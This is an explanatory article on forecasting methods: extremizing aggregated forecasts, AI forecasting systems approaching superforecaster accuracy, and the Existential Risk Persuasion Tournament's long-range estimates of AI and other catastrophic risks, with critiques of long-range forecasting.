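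Atanasov and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the combining method in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017). They randomly assigned more than 2,400 of the project's participants either to trade on prediction markets or to state probabilities, alone or in teams, on 261 events. Market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the stated probabilities. But the teams beat the markets when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to forecasters with good records, and then corrected the result for underconfidence (extremizing). The experiment is strong evidence for these adjustments as a group, but it does not establish how much extremizing contributed.

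Market prices also combine forecasts, and they can be too cautious. In his review of 2020, Sempere pointed out that contracts on a Biden victory still cost 90 to 92 cents on the betting site Polymarket, though he thought a probability above 99% was reasonable. Moving money in and out of such markets was slow and expensive, which probably discouraged traders from correcting the price.

Kokotajlo also reported a more serious doubt from an expert he interviewed, who said newer data suggested that extremizing's success in the tournament had been a fluke. Kokotajlo added that extremizing should help a little most of the time and hurt a lot occasionally. In the worked example, moving from 26% to 17% improves the Brier score by 0.04 if the event does not happen and worsens it by 0.14 if it does, so the change improves the expected score only if the true probability is below about 21%. A tournament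 with unusually few surprises would make extremizing look better than it is, as might the flawed scoring of questions that resolved early. But the expert was anonymous, and Kokotajlo did not give the data.

In *Principled Extremizing of Aggregated Forecasts* (2021), Sevilla tested several methods on about 900 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The geometric mean of odds beat the median, and extremizing improved it further. A method by the computer scientists Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden did best. It moves forecasts away from the base rate (how often such events usually happen) instead of from 50%. These results suggest that the project's gain was not pure luck, although a power that works on one set of questions can fail on the next. People who build forecasting bots still disagree about extremizing, which was one of the contested points in the 37 answers Metaculus received when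 it asked them in the spring of 2026 what others should learn from their experience.

### AI forecasters in the newsletter

In his review of 2020, Sempere sorted forecasting methods by how much data they need. Human judgement suited complex questions with little data, statistical analysis suited questions with a moderate amount, and machine learning needed a vast amount. He thought machine learning was encroaching on statistical analysis, and statistical analysis on human judgement. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, sometimes gave reasonable answers, but he had checked its predictions and called them "pretty terrible".

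*The State of Forecasting*, a later post on the newsletter's site, said that AI systems were becoming more relevant to judgemental forecasting as they improved. Reletter lists the November 2025 issue under a title that ends with the question "AI forecasters on the horizon?" A month later, in *Feedback loops for forecasting funding, builders' programs, corporate forecasting*, Sempere wrote that he was still waiting for a startup to automate human forecasting, and that this kept getting pushed back by a couple of months.

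*AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level* summarises a 2024 study by Schoenegger, Tetlock and colleagues, in which the combined forecasts of 12 language models were about as accurate as those of 925 people in a three-month tournament. The comparison used only 31 questions, too few to rule out a moderate difference in accuracy.

### Parity on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters. Its earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, reported that the superforecasters led by 0.017 Brier points. The best model scored 0.102 in October 2025, compared with 0.117 for the best model a year earlier. If that trend continued, the best model would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027.

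The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026. The top system, Cassi AI's, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. It was slightly less accurate than the superforecasters overall, but if the two were equally accurate, a gap at least that large would appear 41% of the time. It was also the first named system to rank above them on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. AI systems had already matched them in May on questions generated from data series such as share prices, where fast research is especially helpful.

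A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* objected that ForecastBench gave humans the benefit of aggregation by comparing the median of a human crowd with a single model. Cassi's system gets a similar benefit from combining models.

Good Judgment Inc., which sells superforecasters' predictions, made the opposite complaint in *Not So Fast*. The superforecasters had last taken part in 2024, when they worked largely alone and did little updating, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts. The institute also warned that its statistical comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new superforecaster round for the autumn. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the result, but its criticism of the 2024 baseline is sound.

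It also questioned whether the AI systems added anything to the market prices they could see. In an earlier analysis by the institute, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its instructions. Averaging a market price with a near-copy of it adds almost no information, and extremizing the result counts the same evidence twice.

### Choosing whom to combine

To compare bots with people, Metaculus pays a team of ten professional forecasters with excellent records, its "Pros", to answer a sample of the questions in its bot tournaments, and hides their forecasts from the bots. For yes-or-no questions, the bot team's and the Pro team's forecasts are each the median of their members' forecasts. The head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome to the Pro team's, so a negative score means the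 Pros did better.

Against the Pros, the ten best bots scored −20.03 per question in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in the spring of 2026, and −0.26 that summer (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 is like giving the actual outcome 57% when the Pros give it 70%, while −0.26 is like giving it 69.8%. The summer difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). This is good evidence that the gap has become small, but it does not prove that the teams are equal. The best individual humans still have an edge, since four of the Pros beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

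Bots also do well in open contests. The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with one of the companies whose bots compete, wrote in August that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup then under way. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, compared such results to exhibition matches. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, wrote that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. Experts he spoke to thought AI forecasters were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

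Wilson reported that a team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08, which is like giving the actual outcome 62% when the Pros give it 70%. The spring analysis found a similar pattern. The best bot alone scored −4.51, teams of two to ten did somewhat better, and performance then declined until it levelled off at around 50 members. The differences among the small teams could be noise, so there is no evidence for one ideal size.

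The median protects a group against a few bad forecasts, but not against a majority of weak forecasters. If two more people joined the original three and both said 60%, the median would rise from 20% to 60%. Many of the bots probably also made the same mistakes. In the spring, Metaculus ran 65 of them itself, giving them all the same instructions and most of them the same news service. By the rule for averages, a new member helps only if the added disagreement outweighs any loss in average accuracy, and near-copies add very little disagreement.

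An organiser should therefore choose forecasters by their records and then look for those whose errors differ. The records must come from other questions, since picking the winners after the answers are known would reward luck. *FutureEval Spring Results* selected the ten bots on questions that the Pros had not answered. One of them, the open-source bot nostreambot, took the median of forecasts from several leading models and included xAI's Grok because its forecasts had a low correlation with the others'.

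People and AI systems can make the same forecasting errors. Alexander reported that the best human and AI forecasters had both underestimated AI progress year after year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and an average of their forecasts would have been just as wrong.

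## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and long-range forecasts

Most forecasting research concerns events that resolve within a year or two. At the Oxford workshop of June 2022, researchers and forecasters discussed whether skill at such questions carries over to questions about 2100, such as whether humanity will survive the century. Sempere reported in the newsletter that most people there thought forecasting was imperfect but still worth using. He noted that short-term forecasters lean strongly towards expecting things to stay the same, and was not sure that this made sense for technology.

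The same issue gave the example of Google's Minerva model, which had just scored 50.3% on MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems. Sempere, his team Samotsvety and forecasters on two other platforms had all expected much slower progress, and the score was generally above the top of their 95% ranges.

### The goldilocks zone

The forecaster Clay Graubard reminded the workshop that Tetlock first answered people who doubted that anyone could forecast politics by pointing to a "goldilocks zone" of questions less than a few years ahead, where forecasters have good data and do meaningfully better. Questions about human extinction are far outside that zone.

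Graubard developed the objection in a comment under the newsletter. He argued that forecasters of existential risk lack data and theory, and that they also face a system whose parts affect one another, so a small mistake about one part can ruin the whole forecast. His example was the 2016 US election, when FiveThirtyEight gave Hillary Clinton a 71.4% chance and the *Huffington Post* gave her 98%. He attributed the difference to different assumptions about whether the polls in different states could all be wrong together. He wrote that if mistakes like that compounded a few times, the difference between an 85% forecast and a 10% forecast would be effectively zero.

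Sempere replied that the difference might not matter. If both numbers were estimates of existential risk per century, they would justify many of the same actions, given how little people were doing about it. This is a reasonable answer for someone deciding whether to work on the problem. But it does not show that the forecasts have any skill, and it would not help if the plausible range were 0.001% to 10%.

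*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, March 2022) called forecasting tournaments "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts of existential risk, because feedback comes slowly and it is hard to find short-term events that can stand in for long-term outcomes. The tournament that followed was an attempt to work around these problems.

### How the tournament worked

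The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts among the 169 participants. Another of the institute's posts reverses the two numbers, but 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so Williams's count must be right.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the four stages in a podcast interview, *#200* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made forecasts without seeing anyone else's. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage the organisers merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth each team looked at other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage and had to explain them, which produced more than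 five million words of argument.

Every participant forecast the main risks and received a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions, such as the cost of the largest AI training run. For dates after 2030, the institute used reciprocal scoring, in which participants had to predict the forecasts of both superforecasters and experts. To encourage persuasion, it paid cash prizes to participants whose teammates voted their comments and explanations the most useful.

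The organisers spent about six months on definitions. They defined a catastrophe as more than 10% of humans dying within five years, and extinction as the human population falling below 5,000.

### The forecasts

The table gives each group's median forecast for 2100, from figures published by the Forecasting Research Institute and from Karger's interview. The all-cause figures include every expert, and the others include only experts in the relevant field.

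| Risk by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, all causes | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction, all causes | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Extinction from non-human causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% |

The experts put the chance of extinction from AI and from nuclear war seven or eight times higher than the other group did. But the two groups gave almost the same number for asteroids and similar dangers, where people can work from a long record of past events.

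The groups disagreed less about how capable AI would become. The experts expected advanced AI by 2046, and the superforecasters expected it by 2060. The experts expected an AI system to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters expected this by 2050. But the experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. So much of the disagreement was about what advanced AI would do to the world.

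In the team discussions, sceptics argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI system would gain little by reaching them. They also expected governments to keep AI away from critical systems. Participants on the other side replied that an AI system might need to succeed only once, and that people would hand over critical systems because AI ran them more efficiently.

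A survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The two questions were worded slightly differently, but the experts' median was still six times the superforecasters' when both groups assumed the same technology.

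The institute also asked how participants would divide an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share. This supports Sempere's reply to Graubard, since people whose probabilities differed eightfold agreed on which risk should get the most extra money. The agreement did not hold for larger sums. When the institute asked how to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on these risks, the superforecasters gave nuclear risk the largest share in their final answers. Karger and his interviewer also discussed a study by the economist Matt Clancy on whether the benefits of science outweigh its dangers. The results depended heavily on which group's forecasts Clancy used.

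### Why so few people changed their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, from July 2023, reported that few people changed their minds over months of debate, even among the most active participants. The clearest change was in forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100, where the experts' median fell from 6% to 3% and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap in percentage points fell by about half, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve. Karger did not put much weight on the change, because news about AI safety could have caused it and because the usual test of statistical significance did not apply to participants who had been talking to each other.

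Dropout makes the change even harder to interpret. About 51% of the experts left, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the most worried experts were more likely to leave, their group's median would have fallen even if nobody changed their mind. A commenter on the announcement suspected the opposite bias, that experts willing to spend months on an odd project were unusually open to strange ideas and so more worried than their colleagues. This is a guess, since nobody measured participants' personalities.

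The groups also differed from the start. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and effective altruists tend to be especially concerned about AI. Karger thought selection could also have worked in the other direction, because the most alarmed experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to take part. Three superforecasters told him they were not taking part because they thought the experts were wrong. He was reassured that the experts' forecasts resembled those in earlier surveys, though these may have attracted similar volunteers. Selection can explain why the groups' forecasts began so far apart, but it doesn't explain why good arguments did so little to narrow the gap.

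Perhaps the participants never discussed AI properly. One commented on the announcement that feedback often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the details, and that their teammates were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another had wanted to set up calls to understand disagreements.

In a follow-up project with 22 people, the institute tested whether shallow engagement explained the disagreement. The worried group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics at 0.1%. The participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and Karger judged that they came to understand each other's arguments, but they barely converged. He therefore rejected that explanation. His conclusion seems right for people with such firm views, though better discussions might still have moved some of the XPT's less committed participants.

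The follow-up gave more support to the idea that the two sides had different assumptions about how the world changes. Each side said how it would update if particular events happened by 2030, and even the most informative question was expected to close only about one point of the 25-point gap. Yet both sides thought that AI would probably surpass humans at nearly all economically important tasks by 2100. Much of their disagreement was about how soon the danger would come, since over the next thousand years the sceptics gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI and the worried group gave 40%.

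In the XPT, people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, which suggests a general belief about how fragile the world is. This explanation has the best evidence of those proposed, but it doesn't establish where such beliefs come from or which of them are right.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) gave a less flattering account in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the version published in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, suggesting that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views, and did so more freely on distant questions, where they didn't risk the embarrassment of being proved wrong. In support, they reported that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and overestimated how worried others were. The first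 finding is weak support, because someone who sincerely expects exponential progress would also make ordinary forecasts for next year and extreme ones for 2100.

Participants who were good at predicting others' forecasts, the skill that reciprocal scoring rewards, gave lower estimates of risk. The five AI experts in the top fifth for this skill had a median of 0.24% for extinction from AI, compared with 3% for all AI experts. If the skill reflects good judgement generally, the low estimates deserve more weight. But the superforecasters did better than the experts only at predicting other superforecasters. They belong to a small community whose members had often discussed forecasting together, so they may just have known each other's opinions.

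### Stating tiny probabilities

The absolute numbers may depend on how the institute asked for them. It also surveyed several hundred members of the public, who gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100, between the superforecasters' figure and the experts'. When it showed them the known probabilities of eight or ten rare events and asked again, their median fell to one in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

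When the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the new lowest number. They may have meant only that extinction was very unlikely. As of the 2024 interview, the institute had not tried this on superforecasters or experts. An employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected it to affect them less, because the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The two groups agreed about asteroids, which suggests that they can handle tiny probabilities when they have a record to work from, but there is no such record for AI.

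### The first questions to resolve

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts on them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* explains that both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this outcome an 8.6% chance, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across this question and three AI benchmarks, including MATH, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

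The experts were clearly less wrong about AI, but these averages cover only four results, all driven by the same rapid improvement in language models. These results also measured AI's capabilities, while the larger disagreement was about its effects on the world.

On climate technology, both groups instead overestimated progress, and the experts missed by more. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts expected 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public.

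Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend rule either.

The institute had hoped that accuracy on these near-term questions would show whose long-term forecasts to trust, but it found almost no correlation between that accuracy and beliefs about any of the long-term risks. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

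### Sempere's case on long-range forecasting

In November 2023, four months after the tournament's results came out, Sempere assessed the field in an essay on the hurdles of forecasting AI. Misha Yagudin gave him early input. Both belonged to Samotsvety, which had published its own forecasts of AI risk, so they were judging work that competed with theirs.

Sempere first argued that forecasters improve by making predictions, checking them and adjusting, which they cannot do many times with questions that take decades to resolve. Practising on past events whose outcomes they do not know helps, but only partly.

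Forecasters may also learn the wrong habits from short-range questions. "Things will change more slowly than you think" is good advice for the next few months but may mislead them about the next few decades. These habits are hard to correct because forecasters often cannot tell where their intuitions come from. The later scoring of the XPT partly supports him, since predicting no change worked well overall while participants badly underestimated AI. But participants also expected too much change in climate technology, so they did not assume slow change everywhere.

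The choice of forecasters was another difficulty. Samotsvety expected more transformative change from AI than the superforecasters in the XPT did, although both groups had good short-term records. One commenter on the tournament's results had pointed out that Samotsvety and Metaculus both did well in Scott Alexander's forecasting contest and both gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that this was a tiny sample. Sempere had an interest in showing that the institute's superforecasters did not represent all good forecasters. Samotsvety does not represent them all either, since it is a small team whose members chose to work together.

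The concepts were vague too. Yagudin knew of at least five definitions of "human-level" AI, and "existential risk" can mean extinction or the loss of most of what humanity could have achieved. Precise definitions take a lot of work, but without them forecasters answer different questions. The XPT defined catastrophe and extinction by counting deaths, so those questions leave out a future in which AI permanently takes control but most people survive.

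Many of the questions also resolve too late to be useful, and some distort incentives. A forecaster who is asked whether AI will bring unimaginable wealth is better off saying no, because a prize would be worth little if the answer were yes. A forecast of high risk may also lead people to reduce the risk, which makes the forecast look wrong.

Sempere's most general worry was that forecasters might not be considering the right explanation. Updating on evidence improves a forecast only if the forecaster already gives the truth some probability. He noted that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had studied the dangers of AI for years, failed to predict the rise of language models.

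Sempere also looked for evidence that long-range forecasting works. Tetlock wrote in 2015 that there was no evidence that anyone could predict politics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious. But in a 2023 study of slow-moving political trends, experts forecasting 25 years ahead had a Brier score of 0.07, which Sempere thought "isn't terrible". This score is hard to judge without knowing how often the events happened. On the 0-to-1 scale, someone who always gave an 8% chance to events that happen 8% of the time would score about the same. Expecting little change also works best for slow-moving trends, so the result is weak evidence that experts could foresee a sudden change from AI.

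Sempere concluded that the XPT had applied the methods of political forecasting to AI "with mixed success". He still thought forecasting did reasonably well compared with alternatives such as books about AI in the abstract, online debate and deferring to prominent intellectuals. He warned against replacing it with scenario planning, which might assume even more about the future and leave people unable to notice if all their scenarios were wrong.
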